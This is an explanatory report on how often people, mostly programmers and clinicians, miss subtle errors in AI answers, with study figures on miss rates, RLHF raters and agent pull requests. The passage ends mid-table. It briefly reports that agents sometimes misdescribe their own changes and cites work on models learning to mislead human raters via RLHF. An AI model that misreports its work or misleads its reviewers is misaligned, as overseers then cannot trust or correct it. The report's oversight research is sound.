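# How Well People Detect Subtle Errors in Expert-Level AI Answers

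## What is a subtle error, and how is its detection measured?

AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants answer questions in medicine, law, programming and mathematics. Paid raters judge these answers when companies train the models, and professionals judge them when they use the models at work. A subtle error is a mistake that makes an answer wrong or unsafe but is not visible on a quick reading. Researchers measure how well people detect such errors by counting how many wrong answers reviewers accept and how many correct ones they reject.

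*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives a short example. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's answer converts the path to its absolute form, then uses startswith() to raise an error unless the result begins with "/safedir". But "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" also begins with "/safedir", so the program opens that file even though it is in a different directory. A symbolic link (a file that points to another location) inside "/safedir" also passes the check, even if it points outside the directory.

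A reader has good reasons to approve this code. It runs and correctly handles the inputs most people would try, opening "/safedir/report.txt" but not "/etc/passwd". It also converts paths to absolute form, which blocks the best-known trick of using ".." to climb out of the directory. Comments explain each step, and the faulty line reads almost like the requirement. To find the flaw, the reader has to think of a directory that nobody mentioned.

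### Who judges AI answers

In the early years of chatbot training, many judges were crowd raters, people paid to work online who didn't need to know the subject. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build language models, Anthropic hired US workers for a 2022 training study from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, chosen from the most prolific, and later hired workers from the freelance site Upwork. Anthropic did not filter them by the quality of their labels. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the team hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

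Contractors with some relevant skill do much of this work too. The code reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' study came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, though some did not know the libraries that a task involved. Ordinary users also contribute when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two answers. Domain experts are people trained in the subject of the answer, such as physicians or mathematicians. They judge AI output in their jobs and label answers for researchers.

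Raters' judgments enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they ask people to choose between answers to the same prompt and train a reward model to predict those preferences. In the standard version, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores. Because the reward model replaces human raters in this last step, a kind of mistake that raters regularly fail to penalize can keep earning reward after their work is done.

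Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often incorrect. A rater shown two wrong answers does the job properly by picking the less wrong one. RLHF is also only one part of current training. For mathematics and code, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check. For the latest systems, there is no public information on how much of the remaining preference data comes from people and how much from other AI models.

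### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Two rates describe a reviewer who accepts or rejects single answers:

- Miss rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers
- False alarm rate = correct answers marked wrong ÷ all correct answers

Papers often use other names, and "false positive" is especially confusing because it can mean either a missed error or a false alarm. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) count a reviewer's approval as the positive result, so their "false positive rate" is the miss rate. McAleese and colleagues count bugs as the positives, so by their convention a false positive is a spurious problem, meaning a nonexistent problem named in a critique. A critique is a written list of the problems a reviewer, human or AI, sees in an answer.

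The definitions of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on how common errors are, but the rates' practical consequences do. If a reviewer checks 1,000 answers, misses 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones, the number of missed errors and false alarms depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

| | 100 answers wrong | 10 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 4 |
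| Wrong answers flagged | 60 | 6 |
| Correct answers flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are real | 40% (60 of 150) | 6% (6 of 105) |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 87% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy if everything is approved | 90% | 99% |

With 100 wrong answers, the reviewer is right 87% of the time and still lets 40 errors through. Somebody who approved all 1,000 answers unread would score higher, at 90%. When only 10 answers are wrong, the reviewer's accuracy goes up slightly, but 99 of the 105 flags are now mistaken, and a colleague who follows up each flag will soon wonder whether it is worth the trouble. Accuracy alone therefore tells little about detection unless the share of wrong answers is known, and a study that mixes correct and wrong answers half and half does not show how useful a reviewer's flags would be where errors are rare. (Rare errors may also change how closely people look, which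 is a separate matter.)

A low miss rate is not proof of skill either, because a reviewer can get one by rejecting nearly everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the checking of AI output. This framework from psychology separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. The usual measure of ability is *d′* = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The reviewer in the table has a *d′* of about 1.5. A more suspicious reviewer with the same *d′* could miss only 20% of the wrong answers, but would flag about 24% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the second reviewer misses 20 errors instead of 40, but accuracy drops from 87% to about 76%. Which reviewer is preferable depends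 on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless check, so for a drug dose the more suspicious one is probably better.

### Where reference labels come from

To compute either rate, researchers need a reference label for each answer, which is the verdict the study treats as true. For programs, the label usually comes from tests. Wen and colleagues used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each and counted a program as correct if it passed them all. For questions about long texts, they used the answer that three to five readers had settled on without a time limit. A proof checker can provide the label in formal mathematics, but in medicine or law it has to come from careful expert review.

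All of these can be wrong. The file-access function would pass its tests unless one of them used a directory with a similar name. Experts disagree, and some questions have no single right answer. If an answer containing an error is labeled correct, a reviewer who objects to the error is scored as raising a false alarm, and a reviewer who misses it is scored as right.

Researchers also have to choose where the errors come from. They can plant errors themselves, which makes scoring easy because they know where each error is and what it breaks. But people who set out to hide a bug may not make the mistakes that a model makes. Researchers can instead use natural errors, which the model made unprompted. Without an automatic test, however, they can count only the natural errors that somebody has found, which favours errors that are easy to find. McAleese and colleagues used both kinds and found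 that the bugs their contractors had planted were more severe and harder for people to catch than natural bugs that an earlier rater had reported.

Errors that the expert labelers overlook can greatly distort a measured miss rate. Suppose an expert panel has found 60 of 100 natural errors, and a new reviewer finds 45 of those 60 and 5 of the other 40. Scored against the panel, the reviewer has missed 25% of the errors, but the true figure is 50%. The 5 errors that only this reviewer noticed may also be counted as false alarms. Studies of natural errors that rely on expert labels therefore tend to understate reviewers' miss rates, unless the experts had far more time or better tools than the reviewers. Studies that use planted errors can understate or overstate miss rates, depending on how well the errors were hidden.

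### FindTheFlaws

In *FindTheFlaws* (AAAI conference, 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tried to supply better reference labels for difficult subjects. They assembled five datasets of long worked solutions, some correct and some flawed, and recorded what is wrong with the flawed ones.

| Dataset | Subject | Solutions | Usable samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | Model-written, with expert annotations | 222 |
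| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced science | Correct solutions in steps, and flawed ones that experts wrote | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Questions that turn on theorems | Model-written in steps, both correct and flawed | 190 |
| Python650 | Programming | Model-written arguments for and against a proposed program | 1,266 |
| CELS | US law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Model-written, with an expert verdict on every sentence | 372 (4,022 sentences) |

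The datasets mark errors in different ways. In the science and theorem sets, the label gives the first faulty step. For the medical questions, clinicians described the error in words, and for Python650, programmers explained what was wrong with an argument about the code. In CELS, experts judged each sentence, and the evaluation excluded sentences on which they reached no majority. Experts could confirm only 222 of the original 319 medical samples as unambiguous and ready to use.

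With labels of this kind, researchers can test whether a reviewer, human or AI, recognizes that a solution is flawed and whether the reviewer can identify the flaw. A reviewer can correctly reject a solution without identifying its recorded error. On the medical set, Recchia and colleagues compared AI models with a single clinician. The extended version of the paper, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reports a specificity of 0.444 and a recall of 0.919 for that clinician. Correct solutions are the positive class, so the clinician missed about 56% of the flawed solutions and wrongly rejected about 8% of the correct ones. The clinician named the recorded error in only 34% of the flawed solutions, which suggests that roughly one in five of the correct rejections were made for some other reason. The best AI model tested, from the first half of 2025, named the recorded error in 80% of the flawed solutions.

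A single clinician is a weak baseline, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge, and several working together might have done better. The questions were also chosen to be adversarial, and 160 of the 222 solutions are flawed. The 56% miss rate therefore applies to hard cases, not to everyday medical questions.

Programmers had even more trouble with a subset of Python650 in which an argument reaches the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. Human experts identified the recorded flaw in 26% of these cases, and the best model did so in 40%. Ambiguity may explain part of the low human rate, because the experts often disagreed with each other. But the rate is also what we would expect if people stop looking for flaws once the conclusion seems right. A study that records only "accept" or "reject" cannot measure this kind of failure.

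Planted errors are a problem in these datasets too. All the errors in the medical set are natural, but experts wrote the flawed science solutions, and models produced other flaws on request. Recchia and colleagues note that this mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model would produce.

### How test conditions change the result

Miss rates from different studies should not be compared as if they measured one human ability, because they depend on the reviewers and their working conditions, which vary widely. Wen and colleagues gave reviewers three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, and ten minutes to judge a program. The contractors of McAleese and colleagues spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and the clinicians who worked on FindTheFlaws spent a median of 29 minutes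 on each question.

The effect of time pressure itself is less certain. In a pathology experiment, 28 medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The experiment tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong advice overturned an initially correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This is not a miss rate, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right. The share stayed the same under time pressure, but when the experts had to hurry, the estimates they changed from right to wrong were further off. An earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), found no significant effect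 of time pressure on overall performance.

Pay has a modest effect on accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, offered raters a bonus for accuracy. Among raters who worked without AI help, overall accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that chance could explain. On the items that the AI model had got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which is barely statistically significant. If the gain is real, the bonus helped mainly on the harder items, which the overall average obscures. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested extra pay for solving a task oneself instead of accepting the AI's recommendation. This reduced overreliance (following the AI when it was likely to be wrong), but some participants submitted the AI's answer as their own to collect the money.

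How reviewers are paid can also affect the results. Wen and colleagues paid programmers $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one and $2 for "unsure", to discourage noncommittal answers. They also counted "unsure" as a rejection, so a reviewer who couldn't tell whether a program worked did not add to the miss rate.

Tools help most when they can expose the error directly. The programmers in that study could run the code and write their own tests. So could the contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study, who could also look things up and decline tasks. A reviewer who can only read the file-access function has to find the flaw by reasoning. Being able to run it helps, but reviewers will think of trying "/safedir_old" only if they already suspect the comparison of directory names.

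The last condition is what reviewers know about the AI before they start. Participants in an error-detection experiment usually expect errors, but an office worker with a deadline may not. Warnings have had mixed results. After an advance warning in FindTheFlaws, only one clinician's rate of agreement with the model changed. Specific information seems to have more effect. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people with a weak AI adviser became less accurate than they had been on their own, unless they knew how accurate the adviser was. Those who knew relied on it less and avoided the loss. General reminders may add little for regular users, most of whom already know that AI makes mistakes. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) gave low marks to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes", though phrases people dislike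 may still prompt them to check.

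## How often do programmers miss errors in AI code and technical answers?

Unlike most readers, programmers can check AI answers by running the code, but they still miss many errors. In a small 2023 experiment, programmers missed 39% of the wrong ChatGPT answers they examined, although they could test code and search the web. Most newer research follows AI-written changes in real software projects. It shows that defects pass review, but usually not the total number of defects, so it gives no miss rate for current models.

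### ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They checked each sentence of the replies against the site's accepted answers, official documentation and other online sources, and found incorrect information in 52% of the replies. A single false statement made a reply count as incorrect, even if its main advice worked. Errors appeared in about 58% of replies to little-read questions, which the training data probably covered less, compared with 45% for popular questions.

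To test whether programmers notice errors in ChatGPT's answers, the researchers recruited 11 students and one professional software engineer. Each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones on up to eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. Participants could run code and read documentation, but they could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They completed about five questions each. Although all 12 tested code from at least one answer, they missed 39% of the incorrect answers.

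Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong, so they preferred a wrong ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons. The share must be higher among only the comparisons where ChatGPT was wrong, but Kabir and colleagues don't give that figure.

Seven participants said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Yet familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to missing errors in it, though a study of 12 people could have detected only a very strong relation.

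The 39% is also a rough figure, because it rests on only five wrong answers, and one unusually hard question could shift it a lot. Participants saw a human answer next to ChatGPT's, which may have made the task easier than normal use, and four of them said they compared the two. On the other hand, they were judging solutions to other people's problems, whereas the person who asked the question could have tried the solution in the failing program.

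The 52% error rate is for GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and better models make fewer mistakes. The miss rate has not necessarily fallen, though, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

### Writing code with an AI assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied people who were writing code themselves. They gave 47 participants, most of them students, programming tasks with security pitfalls. They randomly gave 33 participants an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and had the other 14 work without one. Everyone could use the internet. One task was the "/safedir" function that McAleese and colleagues later used as an example.

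| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only in "/safedir" (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. The other group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points in its results. Differences in some specific mistakes, such as failing to handle symbolic links in the file task, were statistically significant. But when Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for security training and experience, the overall effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

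On every task, the participants with AI also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. Within the AI group, those who did badly trusted the assistant most. In the file task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant's ability to write secure code at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 1.5 among the few with secure answers. Secure answers also tended to differ more from what the assistant had proposed, and 87% of them involved significant edits.

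These results combine how often Codex proposed insecure code with how often users failed to notice and fix it, so they reflect the miss rate only indirectly. People who wrote all the code themselves made similar mistakes, and half of them submitted an insecure version of the file function.

Another experiment from the same period found less harm. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that Sandoval and colleagues found only 10% more security bugs in C code written with AI suggestions than in code written without them. The two experiments may not conflict, since C was also the exception in Perry and colleagues' results. Participants in the Perry experiment struggled to get C code from the assistant and never pasted its output directly into their answers to that task, so they had fewer AI errors to miss.

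### Does an "AI" label change how people review code?

Programmers who trust AI code too readily might check it more carefully if it were labeled. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* with 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations, who had an average of seven years' experience. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file and no tests to run. Human programmers wrote all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given passage with the label and others without it. They also planted faults in the files, such as a wrong variable or function call.

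An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at each passage and how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading. Participants spent more time on code with an AI label. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) to their time on a more complex 25-line passage. The length of the jumps hardly changed.

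Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers gave AI-labelled code more time but not more thorough scrutiny. This conclusion depends on whether the length of eye movements is a good measure of thoroughness. They also cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so the extra time might have helped. It is unknown whether the label improved detection, because the researchers did not score how many planted faults people found. They had told participants in advance that their performance would not be assessed.

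The interviews suggest that labelling code as AI-written may change what reviewers look for as well as how closely they look. Twenty participants said they judged all the code by the same criteria, but 12 looked for different things in AI-labelled code. Those who distrusted AI concentrated on the code's logic, while those who trusted it more expected sound logic and looked for poor style or inconsistency. A reviewer with more trust in AI could spend longer on an AI-written function and still miss a wrong calculation.

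In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) studied how labelling a patch as human-written or AI-written affects which patch people choose. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and analysed 93 valid responses, 79 from students. Participants read about four real vulnerabilities in Java software and chose between two patches for each. GPT-4o had written one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, but participants did not know this. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and allowed them to switch.

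Participants switched away from their chosen patch in 17% of cases when they heard that an AI had written it, and in 6% when they heard that a human had. Students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under either label, a sample too small to show that they were unbiased. Participants didn't mention the supposed author in 73% of their explanations for their final choice.

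Before they saw the labels, participants tended to choose a patch if they thought it better preserved the program's existing behaviour and if they better understood how it removed the vulnerability. A one-point advantage on a five-point scale for either judgment multiplied the odds of choosing a patch by about 2.5. Participants also tended to favour patches that they believed removed the vulnerability and could be applied without changes. At the end, 86% of participants said that readability had influenced them.

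These results don't measure whether people can recognize a bad patch, because the patches had no known errors. Each had passed the relevant tests and a manual check by the researchers. But professionals mentioned security in only 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students, and talked more about whether the code was easy to understand. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because they knew the patches had passed tests. If so, passing tests could lead experienced reviewers to pay less attention to errors that the tests don't cover. The researchers propose a follow-up in which some participants start from patches that are plausible but wrong.

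### Pull requests from coding agents

Coding agents such as Devin, Claude Code and Codex (a newer product with the same name as the early model) can make a complete change to a program and submit it as a pull request. Others can review a pull request before somebody merges it into the shared code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 71% of 33,596 agent pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub were eventually merged. The rate was 84% for documentation changes, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements.

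A merge does not mean that a person examined the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which 61% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. Rejection is also weak evidence that a reviewer found an error. In another study the paper cites, only 36% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Others may have been rejected because, for example, another change had already solved the problem.

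Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied merged code changes by five AI agents and by humans in the same popular open-source projects, mostly from the first half of 2025. For each change, they searched the next 30 days for a fix to the same files. An AI judge, which they checked against human reviewers, then assessed whether the fix corrected a problem that the original change had introduced.

Over the same period, 3.7% of merged agent changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes recorded within the 30 days came in the first week. Agent changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review time and fewer review comments, but this link disappeared or reversed in comparisons within a single project.

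The 3.7% is a minimum for the share of merged changes with a defect, because it leaves out defects that took more than 30 days to fix, were fixed in a different file, or have not been found. It also doesn't measure the miss rate, which is the share of faulty changes that reviewers approve. If 8% of submitted changes are faulty and reviewers stop half of them while approving everything else, about 4% of merged changes will be faulty, although the miss rate is 50%. Reviewers who stop nothing could produce the same 4% if only 4% of submitted changes are faulty.

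Other researchers have inspected the merged code directly. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes that agents had written for Python projects. Most of the problems they found were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain or more likely to fail. Bugs were less frequent but often severe. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 675 agent contributions related to security. The recurring weaknesses included injection flaws, which let an attacker's text run as a command, and path traversal, the type of flaw in the "/safedir" function. Maintainers merged many of the flawed contributions and often rejected others for inactivity or missing tests.

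*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agent pull requests were less likely than human ones to contain a security smell, a pattern that often signals a vulnerability; 2.9% of agent pull requests had one. Agent changes may still need more fixes, because a scanner that looks for known patterns won't detect that a function calculates the wrong result.

Inside companies, the larger change may be in how much reviewing people do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and each reviewer had roughly twice as many. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from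 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all pull requests.

Reviewers appeared to check AI code at least as closely as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to review. Human review became thinner for all code because there was so much more of it, while the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The researchers found no increase in the proportion of changes that undid earlier work, or in bug fixes soon after a merge. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though security holes and errors that have not yet caused trouble can be absent from such records.

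### How review of human-written code compares

Errors in human-written code pass review too. The 2.3% of human changes that needed a fix within 30 days had all been merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports that 11.5% of human changes were reverted, or undone, within 90 days. The gap shows how strongly these figures depend on what researchers count. Teams may also revert changes for reasons other than errors, such as dropping a feature.

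Code review normally does more than find bugs. Khojah and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects by Beller and colleagues in which only 15% of the changes made during review concerned how the program worked. The rest improved things like structure and documentation. The study counted the changes that reviewers prompted, not the errors they overlooked, so it doesn't show what share of bugs they missed. But its results mean that an approved change may have had little testing of its logic, whoever wrote it.

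A fair comparison of miss rates would give the same reviewers equally difficult errors in human and AI code. The pull-request studies above instead compare different changes that went through different amounts of review, so the higher odds of a later fix for agent changes could come from worse code or worse checking. Khojah and colleagues held the code constant and varied only the label, but did not measure error detection.

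The errors are often the same. One of the vulnerabilities in Iannone and colleagues' experiment came from Apache Commons Compress, a widely used open-source library for handling compressed files. The library contained the "/safedir" and "/safedir_old" mistake, so unpacking a specially crafted archive could place files outside the target directory, in a neighbouring directory whose name began with the target's name.

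The amount of code per reviewer and how much reviewers can infer from its author seem more specific to AI. A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said they assumed a person who wrote strangely complex code probably had a reason for it, but found the same complexity suspicious when it came from an AI. A reviewer can ask a human colleague for that reason. An agent can also explain its code, but the explanation may be as mistaken as the code, and research cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents sometimes misdescribe their own changes.

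### Which bugs get through, and what running the code reveals

Running a program quickly exposes code that cannot work at all, but such errors were already rare in ChatGPT's answers in 2023. Only 2% of the code errors that Kabir and colleagues found were syntax errors, while 48% were logic errors and 39% involved the wrong use of a library or function. A call to a function that doesn't exist fails at once, but a call to an unsuitable one may produce no error message.

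Testing helped one participant in Perry and colleagues' experiment fix the assistant's code for signing a message, but it did not reveal that the code was insecure. The code failed at first, and the error message showed that an import statement was missing. The participant added the import, wrote some tests and submitted the program when it passed them. Insecure programs in this task usually used a library with an unsafe source of randomness. The documentation for the libraries that the assistant proposed often warned that they were insecure.

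The signature method, ECDSA, uses a fresh secret number *k* for each signature. Part of the signature is *s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*, in modular arithmetic, where *d* is the private key, *z* comes from the message and *r* comes from *k*. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows *z*, *r* and *s*. If they can also guess *k*, they can calculate the private key as *d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r* and forge signatures. But a signature made with a guessable *k* is still valid, so a test that signs a message and verifies the result will pass without revealing this fault.

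Programmers miss errors in edge cases simply because they don't test them. Another participant asked for a C function that turns 7000000 into "7,000,000" and received one that passed the participant's tests. But the function reserved too little memory for the character that marks the end of a piece of text in C. It also had an integer overflow, where a calculation can exceed the largest number the program can store. A typical example is the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, because its positive counterpart is one too large to fit. A program may handle millions of other numbers correctly before it receives that one.

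Security flaws are often edge cases that an attacker can trigger deliberately. In the database task, the assistant often built a command by joining pieces of text, including the student's name. This works for "Alice", but a quotation mark in a name can end the text early, and the database may then treat the rest of the name as part of the command. Testing the code with "O'Brien" would probably have produced an error and revealed the problem. A prepared statement prevents this by keeping the command separate from the data.

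The inefficient text-matching patterns that Rabbi and colleagues found in agent code can be even harder to notice, because they return correct results and their only fault is running time. For example, the pattern (a+)+$ looks for one or more groups of the letter "a" at the end of a text. If the text is a row of *n* a's followed by a "b", a common type of matching program may try all 2^(n−1) ways to divide the row into groups before reporting no match. That is 16 attempts for five a's and more than 500 million for 30, so an attacker could tie up a server with one short message.

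Misread requirements are a different problem because the code may do exactly what its author intended. Kabir and colleagues found conceptual errors, in which ChatGPT missed the point of the question, in 54% of the incorrect answers they analysed. One person asked why the file-upload area on a web page did not appear. ChatGPT discussed file paths and other causes of failed uploads, but the solution was to add an identifier to the upload field in the page's code. The person who asked would have seen immediately that the upload area was still missing, but a reviewer who knew only the reply could run its code, see it work and approve it.

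Tests that an AI writes along with its code may be based on the same misunderstanding of the request, so reviewers do better to write some tests from the original request before they read the solution. Tests still cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. Some developers now use machine-checked proofs for critical code for this reason, but a proof that code meets its specification doesn't catch errors in the specification itself.

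## How often do clinicians miss errors in AI medical advice?

How often clinicians miss errors depends on the task. In one test, two doctors missed about 19% and 29% of the errors researchers had planted in clinical notes. In a radiology experiment, doctors who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25% to 80% of cases, depending on how the AI presented it. Spotting errors in a text, resisting wrong advice and diagnosing a patient without help are different skills, and a doctor who is good at one may be bad at another.

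### AI-drafted replies to patients

Nearly 90% of US health systems have an online portal where patients can message their doctors. In some of these systems, a language model now drafts the reply, and a doctor or nurse decides whether to send it, edit it or write a new one. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of such drafts. In one of these, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, using simulated medical records. About 7% of the drafts would have posed a risk of severe harm or death if a doctor had sent them unedited.

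The 7% is the share of drafts that were dangerous, not the share that doctors would overlook. But when doctors in the same study wrote replies using a draft, their replies became more like GPT-4's in content, so they may have adopted its assessment of the case along with its wording.

In three of the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used only 12% to 20% of the AI drafts, though in one of them the share later rose to 36%. Clinicians also changed nearly all the drafts before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

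Frequent editing doesn't prove that doctors check AI drafts carefully, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong dose in place. Discarded drafts are also hard to interpret. The doctor may have noticed an error, or may just have found it easier to write a short reply than to read a long draft.

Lack of time may be the main obstacle to catching errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, which found that correcting AI drafts may take longer than writing the replies from scratch. If so, drafts save time mainly for doctors who don't check them thoroughly.

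### Planted errors in clinical notes

AI systems also draft notes of patient visits, which clinicians have to check before the notes enter the medical record. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar skill, though with errors that people planted. Slightly more than half of its 3,848 clinical texts contain one error, which can be a wrong diagnosis, drug, treatment, next step or disease-causing organism.

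Most of the texts come from medical exam questions. Annotators turned each question into a short patient history and inserted either the right answer or a wrong one. The other 488 are real notes from hospitals in Washington state. Medical students altered half of these by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one. Each replacement had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so an attentive reader had a fair chance of finding it.

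Two doctors then judged several hundred notes from the test portion, deciding whether each contained an error and, if so, in which sentence. The table compares the doctors with two AI models from 2024, combining the published results for the five types of error. The doctors' false alarm rates assume that the notes they judged had the same proportion of notes with errors as the full test.

| Reviewer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Faulty notes in which the reviewer named the right sentence |
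|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 19% | about 22% | 66% |
| Doctor 2 | 29% | about 28% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% | 54% |
| o1-preview | 5% | 62% | 83% |

Both doctors named the faulty sentence equally often. Doctor 1 had a lower miss rate only because this doctor flagged some faulty notes for the wrong reason. The problem was worst in the real hospital notes, where Doctor 1 judged correctly whether a note contained an error in 76% of cases, but pointed to the right sentence, or correctly found no error, in only 42%.

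OpenAI's o1-preview missed few errors because it flagged most notes, including most of the correct ones. A clinic that used it as a checker would have had to handle many false alarms. Both models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how doctors and current AI would rank.

One of the exam-based notes describes a 23-year-old man who collapsed while pitching in a baseball game. It lists the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve that typically causes a murmur, but also records that no murmur was audible. Both doctors corrected the diagnosis to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also detected the conflict, but its correction added a murmur to the note and kept the wrong diagnosis.

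Other errors depend on clinical judgment. In one note, a 50-year-old woman with stomach pain, heartburn and signs of anaemia had a test for hidden blood in the stool. According to the reference label, the doctor should have referred her for an endoscopy, an examination of the digestive tract with a camera. Doctor 2 accepted the note, and Doctor 1 objected instead to the lack of follow-up after an earlier cervical biopsy. Nothing in the note contradicts the stool test, so a reviewer who considers it a reasonable first step counts as having missed an error.

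Results from two people can't be generalized to all doctors, and these two knew they were looking for errors. Medical notes have long contained errors. In a US survey that Ben Abacha and colleagues cite, one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, and 40% of those who reported one considered it serious.

### Wrong advice during a diagnosis

A doctor who asks an AI for a diagnosis has to decide whether the suggestion fits the patient, rather than find a faulty sentence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how wrong suggestions affect this decision among 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically.

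Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Sound advice | Wrong advice in three of six cases |
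|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

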